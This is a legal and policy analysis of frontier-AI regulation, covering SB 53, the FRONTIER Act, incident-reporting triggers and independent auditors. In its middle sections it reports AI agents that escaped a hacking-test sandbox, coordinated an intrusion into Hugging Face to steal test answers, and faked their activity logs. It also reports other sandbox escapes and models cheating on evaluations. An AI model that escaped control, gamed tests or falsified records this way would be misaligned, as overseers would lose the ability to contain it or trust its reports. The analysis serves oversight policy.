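Questions about OpenAI's safeguards came up again in July, after OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines* (2026) that experts were asking whether OpenAI had properly applied its misalignment safeguards, this time to large-scale internal use.

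Attorney General Rob Bonta then opened a formal investigation into the attack. At the end of September, he subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company. His office's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), also described wider monitoring of the industry's compliance with California law. OpenAI told CBS News that it looked forward to providing information and had strengthened safeguards across its research systems (*California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*).

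On 16 November, Bonta sued the company. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), his office accused OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. The suit alleges public nuisance and unfair or fraudulent business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta's office also complained that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions about other incidents.

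The Los Angeles Times account mentions neither SB 53 nor GPT-5.3-Codex. SB 53 leaves existing duties and remedies in place, so the state can use older laws alongside it, and a public nuisance claim does not depend on the wording of OpenAI's plan. A judgment only on claims under older laws would leave the February dispute unresolved. Developers would still not know how a court reads an ambiguous framework, which is what they most need to know when writing one.

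### Redactions and false statements

SB 53 allows developers to redact the documents they publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

Some redactions are sensible, because a precise description of the questions a filter catches would help an attacker write one it misses. But a developer could also publish a plan to withhold any model that scores above a certain threshold on a test, and redact both the threshold and the test. Readers would know that a threshold exists but couldn't tell whether the company had respected it. SB 53 doesn't require the developer to send anyone the full version, so the Attorney General would have to demand it.

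The FRONTIER Act requires the developer to send an unredacted copy to the Under Secretary and, in exchange, gives developers more room to withhold information from the public. It omits the requirement that a redaction be necessary and adds the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" to the permitted grounds. Mitigations are risk-prevention mechanisms, so a company could try to redact them, even though they are the part of the plan that readers most need. The Under Secretary could limit such redactions by setting standards for how developers justify them.

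SB 53 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their framework. To meet opponents' concerns, legislators added an exception for statements that are both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances, so sincere belief alone is not enough.

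The FRONTIER Act's ban covers only what a developer "knowingly" misstates in a transparency report. SB 53 would cover a chief executive's false claim to an interviewer that the company had followed its framework, but this part of the federal bill would not. The federal ban's good-faith exception adds little, because a developer that knows a statement is false can hardly have made it in good faith.

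### The constitutional objection

The First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. Since a 1985 Supreme Court case on lawyers' advertising, courts have been more lenient when a rule requires a business to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about its product. A model's release date and supported languages easily fit that description. But assessing whether the model could contribute to mass casualties is partly a matter of judgement, and experts disagree about how to do it.

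Two 2024 rulings from the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, give developers some basis for a First Amendment challenge to SB 53. In a case brought by X Corp., the court found that the state had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. In a case brought by the trade group NetChoice, it reached the same conclusion about a requirement that online businesses write reports on the risks their products pose to children. The NetChoice case is the closer parallel because SB 53 also makes companies put their views about danger in writing.

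California has reasonable answers. The reports concern a company's own product and testing, the developer chooses its own words, and bioweapons are a less political subject than hate speech. The legislature found that the major developers already published such frameworks voluntarily. That makes the burden look lighter, but a company's willingness to speak does not by itself allow the state to compel it to do so. If a court struck down the risk summaries, SB 53's severability clause would keep the rest of the law in force.

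The litigation so far concerns AB 2013. Elon Musk's company xAI sued in federal court at the end of December 2025, days before the law took effect. It argued that the disclosures would compel speech and destroy the value of trade secrets without compensation, and that the law was too vague. In March 2026 the judge refused to suspend the law while the case proceeded, but did not finally decide the constitutional claims.

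Even a final ruling on AB 2013 would only partly show how SB 53 would fare in court. SB 53 is more vulnerable to a compelled-speech challenge, because the forecasts of catastrophe it requires are further from plain fact than the dataset sources and sizes that AB 2013 covers, but it is less vulnerable on trade secrets, because developers can redact them.

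## Which incidents must be reported, and the case of July 2026

Developers prepare frameworks and transparency reports in advance, but after an incident they have to decide quickly whether the law requires a report. California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident identically, as Arnold and Llerena point out in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (2026). In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into another company's systems, and California officials concluded that the definition did not cover the break-in.

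### The four categories

The quoted words in this table come from the California Legislature's enacted text of SB 53.

| Category | Operative words | Requires actual harm? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of" a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury" | Yes, at least one injury |
| Catastrophic harm | "Harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" | Yes, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage |
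| Loss of control | "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury" | Yes, at least one injury |
| Deception | A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" | No |

The deception category has an exception for an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", so a developer does not have to report that its model lied in a test designed to see whether it would.

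Under the injury requirement, if a thief copies a frontier model's weights and sells them to a foreign intelligence service, the developer does not have to report the theft until someone is hurt. By then, it may be impossible to trace the injury to the theft. This fits poorly with the legislature's own finding that timely reports let the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public, which suggests that reports should come before the harm. Arnold and Llerena similarly argue that if developers report only deaths and enormous losses, the government learns little that it would not already know.

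### Deadlines and recipients

In California, a developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the example of a developer that finds its model has helped make a bioweapon. The developer would alert law enforcement first and still have to report to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days.

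New York requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls a marked departure from California's law. Reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services. New York also has a 24-hour deadline when there is imminent danger to life, according to *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* on Kris Yotam's wiki. Illinois also requires reports within 72 hours, to a state agency.

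The reports can be very short. California requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the event involved internal use. New York requires the same information, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. But New York's office can adopt rules to implement the law (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*). It might use this power to clarify vague phrases such as "materially increased", but it probably could not remove the injury requirement, which is in the statute.

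Members of the public can report incidents in both states. California must review every report from a developer but can choose whether to review those from the public. California's public records law does not apply to the reports, so the public would normally see only the anonymised annual summary that the Office of Emergency Services must produce from January 2027.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

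In July 2026, OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack. It had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and confined the models to an environment without internet access. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to find the answers to the test, apparently without being told to. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose models were responsible. On 21 July, OpenAI said that the models were its own and that one was an unreleased model more capable than anything it had on sale.

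In late August, the nonprofit research group METR published the results of an independent investigation. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, about 1,200 agents (copies of a model that work without supervision) had found a shared message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents had also faked parts of their activity logs.

By then, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, had told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. He was clearly right about three of the four categories.

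**Weights.** The models broke into Hugging Face to get test answers, and nobody was injured. Even if they had copied a frontier model's weights, the incident would not have fit this category, which requires an injury.

**Catastrophic harm.** On the natural reading of SB 53, a catastrophic risk materialises only when harm occurs on the scale of the legal definition, and the break-in caused nothing close to that. It did resemble two of the routes to catastrophe that the law lists, because it was a cyberattack without human supervision and the models had evaded their developer's control.

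**Loss of control.** This category in SB 53 requires death or bodily injury, so OpenAI had no need to dispute that it had lost control of its models. It could have disputed this because the law does not define "loss of control", although most people would say that OpenAI had lost control of models that left their test environment and attacked another company.

### Whether the models deceived OpenAI

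The deception category is much harder to rule out. Arnold and Llerena, writing in July, found uncertainty about each of its elements.

They thought the models might have used deceptive techniques, since the models bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But the models might have just used every available means to solve the task, and nobody outside OpenAI then knew whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing. METR's findings about the logs, which came out about two weeks after Snow spoke, largely answer this question, because a faked log misleads whoever relies on it to monitor the models, in this case OpenAI.

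The exception for evaluations probably does not apply, because it covers only an evaluation designed to elicit the deception itself. OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking and did not ask the models to conceal their activity from its staff. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exception is narrower than that.

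An earlier case described by KQED fits the exception better. In April, a researcher asked an early version of Mythos, an Anthropic model, to escape from a sealed-off computer system and get a message out. Mythos did so, then found a way to reach the wider internet. The researcher had asked for the escape, so any deception in carrying it out would fall within the exception. It is less clear whether the exception also covers finding a way to reach the wider internet.

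The remaining requirement is that the deception demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk", which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest element to satisfy. The break-in caused limited financial loss and no injuries, far short of 50 casualties. They also observed that almost any improvement in a model's abilities increases the potential for harm, so a loose reading of the phrase would cover nearly everything.

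One could reasonably argue the opposite, because the element concerns risk, so the small actual loss should not decide the matter. The law lists unsupervised cyberattacks as one of the routes to catastrophe, and hundreds of agents had just carried one out against a target they chose themselves, while some of the records that should have exposed them were false. It is hard to see what would demonstrate an increased risk of this kind if that does not. But SB 53 sets no baseline for measuring the increase, and a court could agree with the state.

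The Office of Emergency Services later told Mission Local that SB 53 "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That is true, and it would be a good answer about an ordinary data theft, but it is a weak answer here because OpenAI's own models were the attackers.

If the duty did apply, OpenAI's report was due by about 5 August, 15 days after its announcement. The missing report made little practical difference, because OpenAI's public statement already contained more than California's short form requires, and OpenAI told Bloomberg, according to KQED, that it had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities. Arnold and Llerena list questions that OpenAI did not have to answer in either the report or the statement, such as how hard it was to escape the test environment, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen similar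 incidents before. The last question turned out to be important because, according to Mission Local, OpenAI has acknowledged that it detected irregular activity in May.

SB 53 also did not cover several other incidents that companies disclosed over the summer, in which models from Anthropic and Meta gained access to outside organisations' systems. Mission Local adds a May incident in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. These cases matter more for judging the law than the Hugging Face break-in does. Hugging Face would have noticed that break-in whatever the law required, but the German incident became public only because Reuters uncovered it, and the victim of a quieter intrusion may never learn whose model was responsible.

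### How California narrowed the definition

SB 53 originally defined reportable incidents much more broadly. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the July 2025 text covered any unauthorised access to a model's weights, whether or not it hurt anyone. Loss of control counted if it caused death, injury or "damage to rights in money or property". Deception counted even if it was not shown to increase the risk of catastrophe.

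The committee approved the bill that month by 10 votes to 0. By early September, legislators had narrowed it. According to the committee's second analysis, the changes included reducing some incident categories to "those that actually result in harm". That describes the changes to the categories for weights and loss of control. The deception category instead gained the test of increased catastrophic risk that made the Hugging Face case so uncertain.

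Under the July 2025 wording, OpenAI would very probably have had to report the break-in. Faked logs would have been enough for the deception category, unless the company could show that it had designed the test to produce them. The intrusion into Hugging Face's data and the company's costs in responding would probably have counted as damage to property rights.

Some of the narrowing was sensible. Models often take shortcuts and hide them, and the July text would have required developers to report a model that hid a failed software test from engineers during routine work. The change to the weights category is harder to defend. Thefts of frontier model weights should be rare and very serious, so reports of them would not overwhelm anyone. The July wording covered any unauthorised access, including an employee opening the wrong folder, but legislators could have excluded such minor cases without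 requiring an injury.

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said at the August hearing that it was "no secret" that when the law passed, no frontier company had met the thresholds for an incident report. She said legislators were writing for models that did not yet exist. Wiener told Mission Local that the vetoed SB 1047 would have covered the break-in because it had several triggers.

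### The federal triggers

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act has the same four incident categories as SB 53, but it removes the injury requirement from two of them. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights and any loss of control of a frontier model would have to be reported. The categories for catastrophic harm and deception are almost unchanged.

| Category | SB 53, July 2025 text | SB 53 as enacted | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text |
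|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | No sign that the models took any | No, and nobody was injured | No sign that the models took any |
| Catastrophic harm | No | No | No |
| Loss of control | Probably covered | Not covered, because nobody was injured | Probably covered |
| Deception | Probably covered | Uncertain | Uncertain |

The federal bill does not define loss of control either, and Arnold and Llerena warn that the phrase is hard to define and arguably does not fit the Hugging Face case. OpenAI could argue that it never lost the ability to switch the models off, but that defence would make little sense if its staff did not know that the models needed switching off. The bill also lists "evading control" of the developer as a route to catastrophe, which suggests that its drafters had in mind models that escape their restrictions, even if someone could still switch them off.

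A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, starting when it learns "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that the incident has occurred. In California the period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so a cautious company might wait until its investigation is finished. If OpenAI first had enough facts on 21 July, the federal deadline would have been 24 July. If the irregular activity in May already showed that models were escaping OpenAI's control, the report would have been due long before the attack on Hugging Face.

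The Under Secretary could, by regulation, require more detailed reports than California does. State attorneys general could opt in to receive copies. If an incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have to tell law enforcement within 24 hours.

According to the summary of the revised bill that Representative Lori Trahan released in November, the bill would also cover near misses, deception of the developer, and incidents that the developer should have known about. How much difference each addition would make depends on the bill's full wording.

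The break-in had a victim, so it was more than a near miss. A near-miss rule would matter more for an incident that OpenAI disclosed separately on 20 July. According to KQED, the company had paused another unreleased model that escaped its isolated environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Nobody seems to have suffered any loss, but the same failure could have been much worse.

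The July bill already covers deception that demonstrates increased catastrophic risk, so the second addition would widen the bill only if it removes or weakens that condition. Without the condition, METR's findings about the logs would probably make the Hugging Face case reportable.

A duty to report what a developer should have known would apply to OpenAI's conduct before the break-in. The July bill counts only facts the developer has learned, so a company that never reads its logs may have nothing to report. Under the broader duty, investigators could ask whether a competent developer would have followed up on the warning signs in May.

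### OpenAI's proposed wording

In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "potential serious incidents", defined as conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and expose that party's confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger protections against models getting around a developer's internal security.

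The definition fits the Hugging Face break-in almost perfectly. It does not require injury, deception or a forecast of catastrophe, and the word "could" means an attempt might be enough. It would also apply before a model's release, when this incident happened.

The quoted sentence fits other incidents less well. The model must threaten both the security and the confidential information of a third party, so agents that hijack a public website but take no private data might not qualify. A model that sabotages its own developer's research has no third-party victim. The sentence also requires developers to monitor for these incidents but not to report them. Unless California also adds the conduct to its list of critical safety incidents, a developer could detect a break-in and not tell the state.

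Governor Newsom's recommendations of 18 November include wider incident reporting and cite dozens of recent cases in which models escaped test environments, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework* (Varona, 2026) describes them as recommendations for legislation, so the present definition stays in force unless the legislature changes it.

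### How broad the definition should be

A broad definition gives officials earlier warning, but it also produces more reports that do not matter, and somebody has to read them.

Aviation provides the best evidence for collecting near misses. In December 1974, a TWA flight approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach procedure and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. Under a rule like SB 53's for loss of control, United would not have had to report the near miss, because its flight landed safely.

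The United States set up a confidential reporting system two years later. Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers report mistakes and hazards to NASA, which removes the names and issues warnings to the industry. NASA cannot punish them, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report promptly. The system now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year. A separate, much narrower rule requires airlines to immediately notify accident investigators of crashes and certain serious events, such as a fire in flight, even if nobody is hurt.

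Newsom's expert working group recommended something similar for AI in 2025, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users. SB 53 has both channels, but its mandatory list has no equivalent of the fire in flight. The law also has no good way to pass lessons from one developer to another. The state can share a report with other parts of government, but a rival developer with the same weakness might see only an anonymised summary months later, much as TWA's pilots never got United's warning.

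When the limits of a reporting duty are unclear, companies may contact the regulator about incidents they don't need to report, as happened with data protection in Britain. In 2018, companies there had to start reporting many personal data breaches within 72 hours. That September, a deputy commissioner at the national regulator said that its phone line was receiving about 500 calls a week, and that roughly a third of the callers decided after talking to staff that their breach did not need reporting. The regulator could filter out these cases by phone, but this took staff time.

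Frontier AI has only a handful of developers, but each runs so many agents that a flood of reports is still possible. Suppose a company runs 100,000 agent sessions a day, and one in 10,000 tries to get around a restriction. That is ten attempts a day, or 3,650 a year. The true rate could be higher during difficult tests. Arnold and Llerena quote a METR finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat on our hardest evaluation tasks". A rule that treated each attempt as a separate incident would make the Hugging Face break-in hard to find among thousands of minor cases.

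They propose varying the burden with the seriousness of the event. Developers could file short reports on a wide range of incidents and make more demanding disclosures for the present narrow categories. They could combine minor cases into periodic reports. Where a fast report would interfere with the response, developers could send a brief notice first and the details later. Officials could also adjust the categories by regulation as they learn which events matter.

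Different reporting rules for different kinds of incident seem better than one threshold for everything. Theft of weights and unauthorised access to an outside company's systems are serious enough to report individually, even if no one is injured. Failed attempts to escape a test could go into a quarterly count, which would show whether they were becoming more common or more successful.

A broad duty could still discourage companies from looking for problems, since a developer with poor monitoring would have fewer incidents to report than a careful one. Arnold and Llerena propose minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that companies cannot avoid reporting by testing less. Trahan's "should have known" standard and the duty to monitor in OpenAI's proposal would help for the same reason. Reports from victims offer another check, but only if the victims can identify the source. On 16 July,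 Hugging Face could have told California about the break-in to its systems, but not which developer to ask about it.

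## Outside auditors, licensed verifiers and whistleblowers

A developer writes its own safety plan, tests its own models and decides whether an event counts as an incident. The outside checks on this work come from auditors who can inspect the company's records and employees willing to report what they see.

### Following a plan and having a good one

A compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework, while an adequacy assessment judges whether the framework and safeguards are good enough to contain the risk.

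Suppose a developer called Alder publishes a framework that promises to ask each new model 50 questions about dangerous viruses and show the results to a committee of vice-presidents before release. Its next model answers 46 correctly. The committee meets for twenty minutes, notes the score and approves the release without any filters. A compliance auditor finds the test results and the minutes, and passes Alder because it followed its framework. An adequacy assessor fails Alder because no score would have stopped the release, and anyone can now consult a model with expert knowledge of dangerous viruses.

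The reverse can also happen. A company with excellent safeguards could fail an audit because it skipped a promised second round of tests.

Compliance audits are still useful, partly because an outsider can usually determine whether a company complied. In the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex, an auditor with access to OpenAI's internal tests could have checked whether they supported the company's claim about long-range autonomy, but could not have settled what the ambiguous sentence in the framework meant.

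### The annual audit in the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act requires every large frontier developer to hire a third party each year to audit its compliance. The auditor must have experience employing or contracting specialists in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the audit's result.

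The developer must give the auditor timely access to its records, staff, systems and unredacted documents, but it may forbid copying, restrict note-taking and require the auditor to read everything on its premises. These restrictions are reasonable for model weights or a list of software vulnerabilities, but an auditor without notes will struggle to defend a critical finding six months later.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with its framework, describe any material deviations and explain the reasons for them. It must also assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have the power to carry it out. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report.

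The bill is unclear about whether officials receive unredacted audit reports. The audit clause gives them only the redacted report, even on request, but a general clause requires developers to send the Under Secretary of Commerce an unredacted copy of anything they redact. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) supported the bill but wanted the sponsors to clarify some auditing provisions, according to *What They're Saying*, from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The sponsors could start by clarifying which version officials receive.

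Developers must publish their first federal framework and hire their first auditor by the same deadline, a year after enactment, so the first audit might have almost no record of compliance to examine.

### The licensed verifier

Very large developers would have to undergo both the annual audit and an ongoing adequacy assessment by an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the Under Secretary. The assessment would cover internal use as well as released models. The developer would have to give the IVO unredacted materials on request, and could impose only security rules that are "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. If the developer materially limited access, the IVO would have to describe the limit in its report.

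The assessment runs in a cycle:

1. At least every six months, the IVO sends a report to the Under Secretary and the developer simultaneously. It lists any failures and recommends corrections.
2. Within 14 days, the developer tells the IVO in writing what it has done or will do about them.
3. Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the Under Secretary its framework, the key findings and the IVO's opinion. It also publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

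The developer and the government receive the report at the same time, so the developer has no formal opportunity to soften it first. If new information undermines an earlier favourable finding, the IVO has seven days to file a supplemental report. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a critical safety incident.

If the IVO determines that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may then consider an emergency order. The 72 hours start when the IVO makes its determination, so a slow or reluctant IVO could take weeks to decide without missing the deadline.

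To get a licence, an applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan describing its tests, its staff's qualifications and its procedure for correcting deficiencies. The Under Secretary must revoke the licence if the plan proves materially misleading, or if the IVO departs from the plan in a way that seriously impairs its work, uses obsolete methods, loses its independence or fails to meet its statutory duties.

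The IVO also loses its licence if a model it verified fails to meet the bill's standard for risk. It can keep the licence if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and the model fell short because the developer didn't act. This gives IVOs a strong reason to put their concerns in writing. It might also encourage them to write long lists of minor recommendations, mainly to protect their licences.

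The threat of revocation has to be the main check on IVOs, because the bill gives them broad immunity from lawsuits. If a catastrophe happens, victims can sue a licensed IVO only for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which they must prove by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms could buy insurance against a claim for thousands of deaths, so without some immunity there might be no IVOs. But this immunity is so broad that victims could not sue an IVO that was merely careless.

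Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promoted the IVO model, argues that competing licensed verifiers can improve their methods faster than legislators can rewrite a statute. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, said in November, however, that outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His objection is serious for nuclear and biological weapons, where the most relevant knowledge is often classified, but it matters less for judging whether a company's committee has real authority to delay a release.

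IVOs could also take a long time to appear. If Congress enacted the bill on 1 March 2027, the licensing rules would be due by 28 August. Very large developers would not have to hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with capacity to take on the work, so the duty would never begin if nobody qualified for a licence. If the first such licence came in February 2028, developers would have until February 2029 to hire an IVO, and the first report could arrive as late as that summer.

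### Can anyone measure the benchmark?

An IVO must decide whether a developer achieves "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation to ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and magnitude of each.

A model might have expected benefits of $20 billion and some chance of helping to cause an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. US agencies value preventing one death at about $13 million, which puts the harm at $1.3 trillion. The model would pass a cost-benefit analysis if the chance of the epidemic were 1%, because the expected harm would be $13 billion, but fail at 2%, when the expected harm would be $26 billion. No existing test of a model is precise enough to distinguish a 1% chance from a 2% chance.

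For worse catastrophes, the answer depends on even smaller probabilities. With the same values, a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth has an expected harm of about $104 billion, more than five times the benefit. To rule out a one-in-a-million failure rate with 95% confidence, an assessor would need about three million independent trials that resemble real use, with no failures.

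The bill does not require anyone to measure benefits and risks in dollars, but any other way of weighing them would need similar estimates, and developers would supply much of the evidence about benefits. The definition also does not specify whose benefits count, or whether to compare the model with no model or with a rival that already does the same job.

The benchmark would have another problem even if the estimates were perfect. Suppose the chance of the epidemic is 1%, and a $10 million filter would halve it. The filter would prevent $6.5 billion of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But the model already passes without it, because its $20 billion in benefits exceeds the $13 billion in expected harm. The benchmark as written therefore lets developers of more useful models leave more avoidable risk in place. A better one would also test whether any further safeguard is worth its cost.

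Nuclear regulation partly supports the approach. American regulators compare estimates of reactor risk with numerical goals, including a target of no more than one severe core-damage accident per 10,000 reactor-years. But they can base those estimates on decades of records of how often pumps, valves and generators fail. Frontier models have no comparable record, and each new model may fail in new ways.

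An IVO could still hire experts to attack the filters, measure how much a model helps novices with a dangerous task, or check whether engineers would notice an agent leaving its test environment. These tests can expose plainly inadequate safeguards, like Alder's, without producing an exact probability. The Under Secretary must set minimum requirements for assessments, and could base them on such tests instead of asking each IVO to total the benefits and harms.

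### Illinois and California

Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of frontier models, according to Mondaq's *AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. As the Future of Privacy Forum noted, Illinois does not license or oversee the auditors, so developers have more choice of auditor and the state has less control over quality.

California took almost the opposite approach, choosing to vet assessors without requiring any developer to use one. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed SB 813, which has the state's Government Operations Agency designate IVOs. The enacted text (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026) gives the agency until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria and requires it to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies. The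 act explicitly does not require anyone to hire an IVO to develop or deploy a model.

| Scheme | Who must use it | Who can do the work | How often |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act compliance audit | Large and very large developers | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | Yearly |
| FRONTIER Act adequacy assessment | Very large developers | An IVO with a federal licence | At least every six months |
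| Illinois SB 315 audit | Large developers | An independent third party, without a state licence | Yearly from 2028 |
| California SB 813 | Nobody | An IVO that the state has designated | No schedule |

Developers may volunteer for an audit because it could help them in court. SB 813 makes an audit against a recognised standard relevant but not conclusive evidence in lawsuits over harm from an AI system. The original 2025 bill would have gone further by giving certified developers a defence against some injury lawsuits. The enacted version seems better balanced, since a court can give a company credit for a careful audit and still find it negligent.

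SB 813 is unclear about what its IVOs are for. They must have expertise in assessing risk, but the act defines a covered audit as a check of the controls needed to comply with state law. An earlier version also covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to a California Assembly analysis. Without that wording, the act mostly describes compliance audits, which are easier than the risk assessments IVOs must be qualified to do.

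Newsom signed AB 1405 at the same time. It creates a state registry of AI auditors with standards for independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. A registry helps customers check an auditor's credentials, but it does not require developers to hire a registered auditor.

### When the developer chooses and pays

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer chooses and pays its own auditor and independent verification organization (IVO). SB 813 also lets IVOs charge the companies they assess, at reasonable market rates. SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act's audit clause forbid payment that depends on the result, but the FRONTIER Act has no such ban for IVOs and leaves their conflict-of-interest rules to the Under Secretary. Even with a ban, a developer can decline to rehire an assessor that criticized it.

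The Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to financial accounting firms, but the comparison is less reassuring than it sounds. *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* (Germer, 2026) calls the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time.

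Good experimental evidence on this problem comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results in 2013 in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Working with the state regulator, they randomly selected about half of 473 plants to keep the existing system. For the others, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central pool and sent engineers to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

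Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate pollution, when the true figure was 59%. Many of their readings fell just below the limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a violating plant as compliant. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants.

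The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the repeat measurements. It also dealt with readings that an engineer could check with an instrument. An IVO's opinion on whether benefits outweigh catastrophic risk has no true value to check it against, so bias is easier to hide and harder to correct.

Bond ratings provide similar evidence, though not from an experiment. In the early 1970s, Moody's charged companies for rating their bonds, while Standard & Poor's still charged investors. In *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012), John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. Moody's gave higher ratings until 1974, when Standard & Poor's began charging companies too. Standard & Poor's ratings then rose and the gap disappeared.

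Inspecting the auditors also matters. After the Enron scandal, Congress created a board to inspect the firms that audit public companies. The board's staff found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The staff tend to select riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but 46% is still worrying for a profession that has had standards for a century.

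The FRONTIER Act includes several measures that could guard against the same problem. IVOs would have to disclose their funding, and the Government Accountability Office would report each year on their independence and the state of the market. The Under Secretary could order an assessment to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, much as the engineers did in Gujarat. But the bill does not require these repeat assessments, and auditors are likely to take them seriously only if they happen often.

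Whether competition works as Fathom hopes also depends on who chooses the IVO. If developers choose, IVOs have a reason to compete on leniency as well as skill. The threat of losing a licence discourages leniency, but catastrophes are rare and the next contract may be only months away. The market would also have very few clients. An IVO with three very large clients might lose a third of its income if one left, whereas an accounting firm with thousands of clients can risk offending a few.

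Random assignment would remove most of this pressure, although it would be cruder with five developers and three IVOs than with hundreds of factories. One IVO may specialise in biology and another in cybersecurity, and a newly assigned team could spend months learning a company's systems. Assigning each IVO for a fixed term of two or three years would reduce the time lost this way. The bill also lets IVOs subcontract specialised work, which would help if an IVO lacked the expertise for its assignment.

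A fixed fee would stop developers from rewarding a friendly assessor, but it might encourage the assessor to do as little as possible. The Under Secretary could base the fee on the company's size and complexity and pay it from a levy on all very large developers. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a separate body to accredit and fund assessors, on the grounds that safety claims still depend on companies' own tests or on vendors they select.

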